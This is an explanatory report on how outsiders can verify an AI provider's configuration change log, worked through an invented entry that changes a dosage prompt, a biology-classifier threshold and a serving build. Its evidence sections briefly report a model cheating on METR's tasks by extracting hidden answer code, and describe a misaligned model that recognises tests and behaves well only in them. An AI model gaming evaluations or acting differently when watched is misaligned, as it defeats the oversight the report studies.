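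Suppose 2% of the descriptions in a log of 10,000 entries are false. A checker with those average rates would catch 128 of the 200 false descriptions and also flag about 1,370 true ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be right.

Messages that stated a false purpose were the hardest to catch. The model gpt-oss-20B caught only 52% of them, compared with 96% of messages that claimed an extra change. Kimi K2, when given step-by-step instructions, caught 82% of false purposes but wrongly flagged 22% of true messages.

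In one example from the database project Apache Doris, a programmer had deleted a debugging line because it could cause a bug, but the altered message gave "improved monitoring" as the reason. The deletion was visible in the code, and the model accepted the false reason under every prompting method. Newer models are probably much better at detecting contradictions between a message and its code. But code often doesn't show why a change was made, and in those cases even a better model couldn't verify the stated purpose from the code alone.

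### Automated summaries

The simplest way to automate a summary is to give a language model the old and new text, as Willison does with Claude's system prompts. The model can write a good technical description, but it can't reliably explain why the change was made, because the diff doesn't contain a reason, or how the system now behaves, because nobody has run it. Given the dosage line in entry 4127, a model might write, "The provider removed unnecessary warnings after user feedback, making dosage advice clearer." The diff contains no evidence that users gave feedback or that the warnings were unnecessary.

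Another approach compares what the two systems do. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method with four steps:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts from real users to both systems.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and turn each group into one claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
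4. Have a language model judge each claim on 500 new prompts.

The last step produces two numbers:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the claim applies}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right system}}{\text{pairs where the claim applies}}$$

A claim with no information about which system is which would have an accuracy of about 50%.

The method worked well on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It found that the newer version used more tables, a difference Google hadn't documented. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of answers containing a table to 13.9%.

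It also found that a small model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That claim was right about which system it described every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%). A summary listing only frequent differences would have left out the most important one.

In a third test, the researchers trained a model to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this assumption but did report two real side effects of the training, shorter answers and occasional failures. The model's answers never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts gave it a chance to appear. An automated summary of entry 4127 could fail in the same way if it used general chat prompts, since few of those concern medication doses. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest, and they don't consider these methods ready for use as a safety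 audit on their own.

Methods that use a model's internal features have similar problems. Kempf and colleagues tested one that described the extra tables as more pipe and hyphen characters. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) automatically found contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, such as the word "were" in "if you were", but such findings are too fine-grained to help a pharmacist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that some comparisons of model internals report a feature as new when training has only changed how the model represents it, so these findings are hypotheses until tested.

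*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) offers a useful way to score any description of a change. A reader sees the first system's outputs and the description, then predicts the second system's outputs. The experiments compared simple classifiers trained on tables of data. Language models wrote the descriptions, and another language model was the reader.

One test, on one of three datasets, used pairs of logistic regression models (a basic kind of classifier) that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases. With descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reader correctly predicted 64% of outputs where the pair disagreed and 83% where it agreed, or about 79% overall. For decision trees, another kind of classifier, with the same level of disagreement, overall accuracy was 80%, rising to 90% when the describing model also had information about the trees' structure. A reader who simply assumed that the two classifiers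 always agreed would have scored 75% to 80%, so an overall score of about 80% is weak evidence that a description helps. A verifier should look at the score on the cases that changed. For entry 4127, the pharmacist could read the summary and a set of old dosage answers, then mark which answers the summary implies will lose their caution.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system in which the manufacturer makes its predictions before it makes the change. A manufacturer that wants to update an AI-based medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's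 August 2025 version keeps:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited list of specific changes, with a reason for each and the performance the manufacturer expects. The manufacturer also states whether software will make the change automatically and whether every device will get it.
- **Modification protocol:** the methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. It links each change to a test and a pass mark that the manufacturer sets in advance.
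- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The manufacturer deviates from the plan if it doesn't or can't follow it, for instance because the updated device misses its pass mark. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and selling a device that deviates from its plan can lead to legal action. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users about the plan and update the labelling with the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance.

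*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Version 2 also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan allowed the share of patients diagnosed correctly to fall by less than 10 percentage points, both among those with the disease and among those without it.

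The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of them and version 1 identified 34. The update passed, but a difference of three patients could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that the update caused no large loss than that it improved detection. The margin was also generous, given that version 1 found only 41% of cases. The update was made on the grounds that clinical information should help, but the results did not support this among patients with well-preserved lung function, where both versions found just 11.8% of cases.

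An AI provider could do the same. Its plan might allow the biology threshold to move between 0.45 and 0.65 as long as recall on a fixed test set falls by no more than 2 points. The new threshold in entry 4127 is within that range, but recall falls by 10 points, so the change would deviate from the plan regardless of how the provider described it.

This approach is harder to apply when the configuration changes often. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-based devices by June 2026, but that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. A chatbot provider that changes its configuration every week would need automatic tests for its common types of change. It would also need a way to make emergency changes, because providers often add prompt lines in response to problems that nobody foresaw. In those cases, it could make the change at once, log it as unplanned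 and commit to a date for the missing tests.

A chatbot also has no single intended use and often no agreed right answer, whereas surgical tissue was available for about 95% of the patients in the Fibresolve study. Chatbot users find new uses without asking anyone, but according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an FDA plan isn't blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted model replacement.

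Most importantly, the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. A provider that approved its own plan could write it broadly enough to cover any change. The EU's AI Act leaves some room for this problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment for changes the provider defined in advance, and that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

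### Tying a summary to a published rule

Some providers already publish commitments that a summary could refer to, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Chan's post *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow such specs. For each behaviour in the spec, the developer would publish test results before release or explain why it has none. It would also publish results from real use and explain how it measured them.

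Serious violations would get their own reports, each describing what happened, how severe it was, how the company investigated, what it did to fix the problem, and what it changed to prevent a repeat. Chan also wants developers to describe both the processes they intend to follow and the ones they actually follow, since an unexplained gap could indicate a lack of effort.

A provider could use these reports as a baseline in a log entry. Suppose the spec for the chatbot in entry 4127 includes the rule "Warn users when a medicine may be risky for them", and the chatbot followed it in 70% of relevant answers in the last report. In the behavioural summary, the provider can then name the rule and predict the next figure, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. If the provider rewrites the rule at the same time as the prompt, it should report results under both wordings,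 because a looser rule could otherwise be mistaken for better behaviour.

Chan acknowledges that adherence scores may be hard to interpret. A difference between 95% and 98% may not mean much, and a low score may reflect a difficult rule more than a careless company. Developers might also make their rules vaguer, or drop the ones they expect to break. A verifier should therefore keep old versions of the spec alongside the log.

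### A reason and summary for entry 4127

Here is what a good explanation could look like if the provider wrote it before running the tests. All the details are invented.

| Change | Reason | Technical description | Prediction for 15 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | In October, 212 users complained that warnings made routine dosage answers hard to read | One new line about medication doses; no other prompt text changed | Cautions in answers to healthy adults about ordinary doses fall from 60% to below 20%. Suitable cautions for users who mention a risk factor fall by less than 2 points from 70% |
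| Threshold | The classifier flagged 1% of harmless requests; the target was 0.2% | Threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.60; same classifier, inputs and actions | Harmless requests flagged fall from about 100,000 to 20,000 a day. Harmful requests missed rise from about 50 to 150 a day |
| Serving build | The library that reads uploaded files had a security flaw | New version of that library; no change to token selection, number formats or routing | On 1,000 medication questions, at most 10 stated doses differ from the old build's. Two runs of the old build differed on four |

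The public summary could then read:

> Our chatbot will answer routine questions about medicine doses more directly, with fewer warnings. It should still warn people who mention a condition such as an ulcer or kidney disease. Our biology filter will block about 80,000 fewer harmless requests a day, but we expect it to miss about 100 more harmful ones. We have also fixed a security flaw, and the fix should not affect answers. We will publish the results on 15 December.

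The summary includes a drawback that "improved safety and reliability" would have left out, so the biosecurity regulator knows to ask about the extra 100 requests. One of the predictions is also wrong, because suitable cautions fell by 3 points in the invented test of 1,000 questions from users with a risk factor. The provider should add a correction to the log as a new entry and keep the original prediction where the pharmacist can find it.

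## Combining the evidence into a conclusion about one entry

Users of the chatbot in entry 4127 get the new prompt line, the higher threshold and the new serving build at once. A finding on the entry therefore has to cover their combined effect, which can be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

### Reading the three changes together

In a bad case, people word all the harmful requests as questions about doses, so the new prompt line applies to them. On the earlier figures, 50 of these requests a day get past the classifier at a threshold of 0.50, and 150 at 0.60. Suppose the model gives a useful answer to 20% of the requests that get past under the old prompt, and to 40% under the new, more direct one. The table shows the resulting number of harmful answers per day.

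| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.50 | 10 | 20 |
| Threshold of 0.60 | 30 | 60 |

The prompt line alone adds 10 harmful answers a day and the threshold alone adds 20, so a reader of two separate test reports would expect 30 more. Together they add 50, because the threshold change triples the number of requests that reach the model and the prompt line doubles the share it answers. A provider that allowed each change up to 25 extra harmful answers a day could test the two separately, pass both, and deploy a configuration that exceeds the limit.

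Brundage and colleagues list "safe components, unsafe assembly" as an auditing error. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on change control plans, a manufacturer's impact assessment should likewise cover both the impact of each modification and the collective impact of all of them.

An entry with three changes, each on or off, gives eight possible configurations. To decide whether the entry as a whole is acceptable, a tester needs only two, the complete old configuration and the complete new one. The tester needs the other six only if a problem must be traced to one change, or if the provider rolls the changes out on different days and some users get a mixture.

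One way to test a whole configuration is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, don't resemble real use and are easy to recognise as tests. They describe a method that OpenAI developed for new models. OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model write the next answer. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time.

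A provider could replay the same conversations through both configurations of the chatbot, including the classifier. This would work well for the dosage answers but badly for biology, because with one harmful request in 10,000, a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain only about ten.

### From the bare entry to an outside check

The table follows entry 4127 as the provider adds evidence. The results are the invented ones from earlier sections, plus an invented outside check.

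| Evidence added | What a verifier may assert | What remains open | What to request next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare entry) | The provider registered three changes in this form at this time | Whether the changes are live, and whether they make the system safer or riskier | Both full prompts, and the classifier's error rates at both thresholds |
| Classifier error rates | On the provider's figures, about 100 more harmful requests a day reach the model | How many of them the model answers | The model's answers to such requests under both prompts |
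| Build equivalence test: 5 stated doses in 1,000 differ, against 4 between two runs of the old build | With the old prompt and threshold, the new build shows no sign of changing doses | How the build behaves on other topics and with the other two changes | A comparison of the complete old and new configurations |
| Testable summary, with results | Suitable cautions for users with a risk factor fell by about 3 points, more than the provider predicted | Which change caused the fall | A run of the new configuration without the new prompt line |
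| Outside check: an auditor reads the live settings on a sample of servers and repeats the classifier tests | The sampled servers used a threshold of 0.60, and the auditor got similar error rates | Whether other servers match, and whether the tests missed some kind of harm | A list of every test the provider ran on the change, including unpublished ones |

The fourth row gives the pharmacist enough information to decide. The biosecurity regulator still lacks the main number, how many more harmful answers people receive, because nobody has tested the model on the requests that now get past the classifier.

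### How much a passed test is worth

Often the only evidence is that a change passed a test. Its value depends on how much likelier that result is if the change was harmful than if it was not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it converts the odds of harm before the evidence *E* into the odds after it:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid E)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{harmful})}{P(E \mid \text{harmless})}$$

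A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. A ratio below 1 makes harm less likely.

Suppose 5% of changes like entry 4127 are harmful, and a test wrongly fails 5% of harmless changes. Out of 10,000 changes, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are harmless. A test that catches 80% of harmful changes passes 100 of the 500, along with 9,025 harmless ones. Harmful changes therefore make up 100 of the 9,125 passes, or about 1.1%. The same method gives the other rows.

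| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the change is harmful | Chance if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare hash | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| A pass on a test that catches 20% | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 4.2% |
| A pass on a test that catches 80% | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| A failure on a test that catches 80% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 46% |

In the last row, a failure means a 46% chance of harm. The chance is no higher, even though harmless changes fail only 5% of the time, because harmless changes are much more common to begin with. Concluding from the 5% that the chance of harm is 95% is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy, which the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against.

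*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same measure to safety tests, including attacks by human testers. In one example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed set of prompts where harm is rare. But if the attack also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its failure provides no evidence. To interpret a test result, a verifier therefore needs to know both how often the test catches harmful changes and how often it flags harmless ones.

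Kaur also gives a rule for when the evidence is enough. If approving a harmful change would be 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the verifier should approve only when the odds of harm are 1 to 100 or lower. A pass on the test that catches 80% leaves odds of about 1 to 90, so the regulator in this example should ask for slightly more evidence.

### Where the calculation breaks

A verifier could estimate the starting figure of 5% from the share of past entries that the provider later had to reverse. The figure should probably be higher for a change that relaxes a safeguard than for the average entry. If 20% of such changes are harmful, one that passes the better test still has a 5% chance of being harmful, the same as the starting figure in the calculation above.

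To measure a test's catch rate, the provider has to run the test on changes it already knows to be harmful. Kaur calls this a positive control, and observes that almost no laboratory reports the result. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its automated reviewer the code with the bug that kept clearing Claude's reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. One bug is too few to estimate a rate. Even if a test caught 16 of 20 known harmful changes, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, and the chance of harm after a pass would range from 2.4% down to 0.3%.

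The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a simple argument for trusting a model that starts with even odds of being misaligned. If a misaligned model had a 1% chance of misbehaving on each input, passing 1,000 tests would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would also pass all 1,000, so passing doesn't distinguish it from an aligned model.

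When an entry contains only a hash, the chance that the change is harmful stays at 5% only if providers omit evidence equally often for harmful and harmless changes. Suppose instead that they attach test results to 90% of harmless changes and 50% of harmful ones. Among 10,000 changes, 950 harmless and 250 harmful ones would lack results, so an entry without results would have about a 21% chance of being harmful. Once most entries include evidence, a verifier should treat its absence as a warning.

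### One published pass out of five

Now suppose the provider ran five independent tests, each of which catches 80% of harmful changes, and published only one that passed. The verifier has to ask how often a harmful change would pass at least one of the five:

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A harmless change would almost always pass at least one test, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.67. The chance of harm is therefore 3.4%, not the 1.1% that the published result seems to support. If the verifier learned that the other four tests had failed, the chance of harm would be above 99%.

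The number of unpublished tests determines how much the result is worth:

| Tests run, one pass published | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.5% |

Outsiders usually don't know how many tests the provider ran. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) addresses the same problem in public rankings of models by calculating how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. A regulator who needs the chance of harm to be below 2% can use the table in the same way to find that the published pass is good enough only if the provider ran at most two tests.

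Companies do choose among unpublished results in this way. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and then released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured providers test several models privately and submit only the final version's score. In its simulations, picking the best of ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site showed that submitting several identical copies of a model could also help.

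The 3.4% figure is correct only if the five tests are independent. If they were nearly the same test, they would pass or fail together, and one published pass would still leave the figure at about 1.1%. Real cases fall in between. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 similar variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

Similarity between the tests has the opposite effect when the provider publishes all five results and all five are passes. If the tests were independent, the chance of harm would be about 1 in 46,000. But if one in ten harmful changes is of a kind that no test covers, the chance is about 0.7%, barely lower than after a single pass. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the error of treating similar tests as independent "double-counting", and it is a reason to distrust any very small number obtained by multiplying test results.

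The best remedy is for the provider to register each test before running it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a question about unreported tests and suggests publishing a hash of the test plan if the plan has to stay secret. If the provider registered five plans and published one result, the verifier would know to ask about the other four.

Outside checks can be selective too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts that would let a developer block an assessor's findings but require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. A verifier would then at least know that findings existed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not altered its conclusions,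 but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An auditor needs considerable access to detect selective publication. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the first, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors accept most company statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to notice cherry-picked results only from the second level up, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations over several months. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for such an audit is $1 million or more. That is far too much to spend on one log entry, so an auditor would have to sample entries from a longer period.

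### Wording the finding

The Forensic Science Regulator has a verbal scale for likelihood ratios. Evidence that is one to three times as probable under one account as under the other does "not assist" in choosing between them. At three to ten times, it is "slightly more probable" under the favoured account. A pass on the test that catches 80% is 4.75 times as probable if the change is harmless, so it falls in the second range. The pass on the weaker test and the pass selected from five both fall in the first.

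The guidance also distinguishes "I found none of the material" from the claim that none was present. Similarly, a verifier may write that an auditor found no dangerous doses in 3,000 answers, but not that the chatbot never gives one. A verifier should also avoid the phrase "consistent with", because a 79% fall in flags is equally consistent with a better classifier and with the old classifier at a higher threshold.

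A verifier can decline to draw one conclusion and still reach another, as METR did in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said that none of its figures was a robust measurement, but it still judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

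Four terms are enough for most findings on a log entry:

| Term | When to use it | Finding on entry 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | A record or direct check settles the claim | The provider registered the three changes, and the sampled servers used a threshold of 0.60 |
| Supported | The evidence is at least three times as probable if the claim is true | About 100 more harmful requests a day get past the classifier |
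| Not determinable | The evidence is missing, or about as probable either way | Whether users receive more harmful answers, and which change reduced the cautions |
| Contradicted | A record or measurement conflicts with the claim | The provider's prediction that suitable cautions would fall by less than 2 points in its test |

In the last finding, the measured fall was 3 points, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 5, so the true fall could be slightly under 2. The verifier should therefore write that the test result contradicted the prediction, and that a true fall of more than 2 points is supported. For each "not determinable", the verifier should name the test that would settle the question. Here the provider would need to run the new configuration without the prompt line, and send the model the harmful requests that the classifier now misses.

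## When configuration logging becomes an empty formality

A configuration log is an empty formality if nothing likely to appear in it could change a reader's conclusion. Suppose a provider logs 1,000 changes a year, 50 of them harmful, and a regulator has time to investigate 20. If every entry reads "routine update to improve reliability", the regulator can only pick at random and will find one harmful change on average. If the provider instead attaches test results to most entries, and those without results have a 21% chance of being harmful, as in the earlier example, a regulator who investigates 20 entries without results will find about four harmful changes.

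By this standard, an accurate, complete and tamper-proof log can still be empty. It can also be empty for one reader and useful to another. The bare threshold row in entry 4127 doesn't help the hospital pharmacist, but it gives a researcher who counts fallbacks a date to check for a change.

### How a log fills up without informing anyone

The simplest way is to publish only hashes, which give a reader no reason to investigate one entry before another.

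Stock phrases have the same effect and are harder to spot because they look like explanations. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined the five example records that came with Brandes's own format for documenting decisions. All five contained identical instructions for challenging a decision, although one record concerned a disputed data label and another the admission of a piece of software. All five had passed the automated checks.

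A provider can also put many changes into one entry. If each change independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, an entry with 40 of them has an 87% chance of containing at least one harmful change (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>). The reader then has reason to suspect nearly every entry of that size, but doesn't know which of the 40 changes to examine.

Logging too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose a provider logs every restart and spelling correction, producing 5,000 entries a week, of which five are material. A researcher who reads 100 of those entries at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the five. A rule to log "all changes" would produce this result even if the provider didn't intend it.

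Or the log may contain exactly what somebody needs, and nobody reads it.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something like a log for content moderation decisions. When an online platform removes a post or restricts an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that Article 24(5) also requires platforms to send their decisions and reasons, without undue delay, to a database managed by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023.

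In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted between March and October 2024, to see whether the platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections that June. Platforms had described special measures in their own risk reports, such as extra monitoring and dedicated teams, but the researchers found almost no sign of a change in the statements. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had moderated as usual or had taken special measures that left no trace in the data.

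Every platform filled in every compulsory field, including the reason for the action. On average, though, 41% of a platform's statements gave the reason as "scope of platform service", a catch-all category that covers matters as different as nudity, age limits, language and forbidden goods. Soon after the launch, the figure was 43%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used any of the optional fields. An earlier audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that only three of 16 very large platforms stated the language of the content.

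Some of the values were implausible. X reported no delay between content appearing and being moderated, yet it reported no automation in 99% of its statements. It mainly targeted synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people can't easily find by hand at that scale. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date was earlier than the content's publication date. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but comparing the two dates would have caught them.

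A specific label can let outsiders explain a change they otherwise couldn't. When LinkedIn's moderation volume jumped on 11 September 2024, its statements listed the category as harm to civic debate or elections. They also recorded that people had made nearly all the decisions and that the content was about 45 days old. Tessa and colleagues could link the jump to the elections from those details. Facebook's volume jumped on 29 September, but its statements cited the same broad section of Meta's terms as on ordinary days, so outsiders can't tell what happened.

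The Commission has opened formal proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to elections and civic debate. Tessa and colleagues point out that the shortcomings behind those proceedings were not visible in the database.

Stricter forms would help only a little because, as Brandes puts it, "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer." Brandes took one real statement from each of 25 platforms. The database has a field for explaining why the content breaks the rule, but 18 of the statements contained no free text that explained this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a compulsory field, and a check for blank fields would accept that. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead to upload the statement. A language model graded the statements, Brandes checked the grades, and nearly all the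 statements came from a single day, so 18 out of 25 is only a rough estimate, but the two odd entries are still hard to dismiss.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) blames both self-reporting, which lets platforms choose what to disclose, and the design of the forms, which lets them comply with minimal or vague details. A configuration log would share the first problem. It could avoid some of the second by requiring numbers that a reader can compare, such as recall at the old and new thresholds, instead of the categories that the DSA form accepts.

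### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. A device can confirm it has reached the real service by checking a certificate, which a certificate authority should issue only to whoever controls the address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that these were internal tests and that the addresses had been entered incorrectly.

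Fina submitted the twelve certificates to the public Certificate Transparency logs. The certificates looked odd. The one Cloudflare reproduces names a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the website names on the certificates belonged to nobody. But Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Fina had revoked five within an hour of issuing them, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for over three months.

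Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice. It operates some of these logs itself, and it runs a monitor that warns its customers about certificates issued wrongly for their domains. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- The monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- Cloudflare handles so many names and certificates that, without better filters, its staff couldn't keep up with manual reviews.
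- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its own domains.

Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then mishandled two reports sent through its own channel for security flaws, and started to respond on 3 September, after its team saw a message on a public mailing list. In *Incident Report*, a public message sent the same day, Zhang (2025) warned that three of the certificates were still valid.

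Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina by default, but Apple's, Mozilla's, Android's and Chrome's did not.

Anyone at Cloudflare who saw one of these entries would have known it was wrong, so the entries could easily have changed a reader's conclusion. An AI provider's log would probably attract fewer readers, because domain owners have a strong motive to look for certificates in their own names, while nobody outside the provider is responsible for the biology threshold in entry 4127. A rule that creates a configuration log should therefore assign someone to read it and fund their time.

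### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. About five months later, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

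The roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have classed its tool as outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done an audit and decided that publishing the result was too risky. Researchers can therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

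Nearly all the audits that did appear reported reassuring ratios, above 0.8, which should have made readers cautious. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and a lower figure is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in the United States. An employer with a worse result had good reason not to publish it, because the maximum fine for a continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adds that the law imposes no obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. Almost any audit a job seeker was likely to see would therefore have been reassuring.

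The city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, didn't read the audits closely either. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

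A rule that required AI providers to log "every material change" would recreate null compliance, because a missing entry could mean either that nothing changed or that the provider considered the change immaterial. A rule that lists the fields to log leaves much less to the provider's judgement but produces more trivial entries. The best compromise is probably to require an entry for every change to a listed field, let the provider mark the changes it considers material, and have the regulator regularly sample the unmarked ones.

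### What the law asks of AI providers

The EU and California both require AI providers to keep or publish records of some changes, but neither requires a public configuration log.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties for these tools, including technical documentation under Article 11 and record-keeping under Article 12. Article 12 logs automatically record events while the system operates. They should help identify risks and substantial modifications, but they are more a record of operation than a history of the settings. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months but needn't publish them.

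A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. It triggers a new assessment, but the provider is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. A verifier should take the start date from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

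Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories keep their model documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after release. For the most capable models, they also give the EU's AI Office a report on severe risks, which is not published in full. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A much weaker biology classifier could require an update. The dosage line in entry 4127 almost certainly wouldn't, even though it matters more to the pharmacist.

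California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of materially changing it, publish the new version with a justification. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These duties concern models, frameworks and incidents, so a provider could probably make all three changes in entry 4127 without reporting any of them.

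The gap also affects companies that build on someone else's model. Punzi and colleagues explain that a company that puts a general-purpose model into a hiring tool is responsible for the tool's compliance but depends on the model's provider for technical information. If the provider changes a classifier or serving build without telling anyone, the company may not realise its documentation is out of date. Even a bare log entry would give it a reason to test again.

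### The case for bare logs

The strongest argument for a log without explanations is that someone may need it after something goes wrong. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the twelve unauthorised certificates 84 minutes after it saw the message on the mailing list. It then identified the rest, dated each one, and used the logs to check that nobody had issued others for any of its names. It could do all this before Fina had explained anything. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't insist on logged certificates and Fina could have left these out of the logs.

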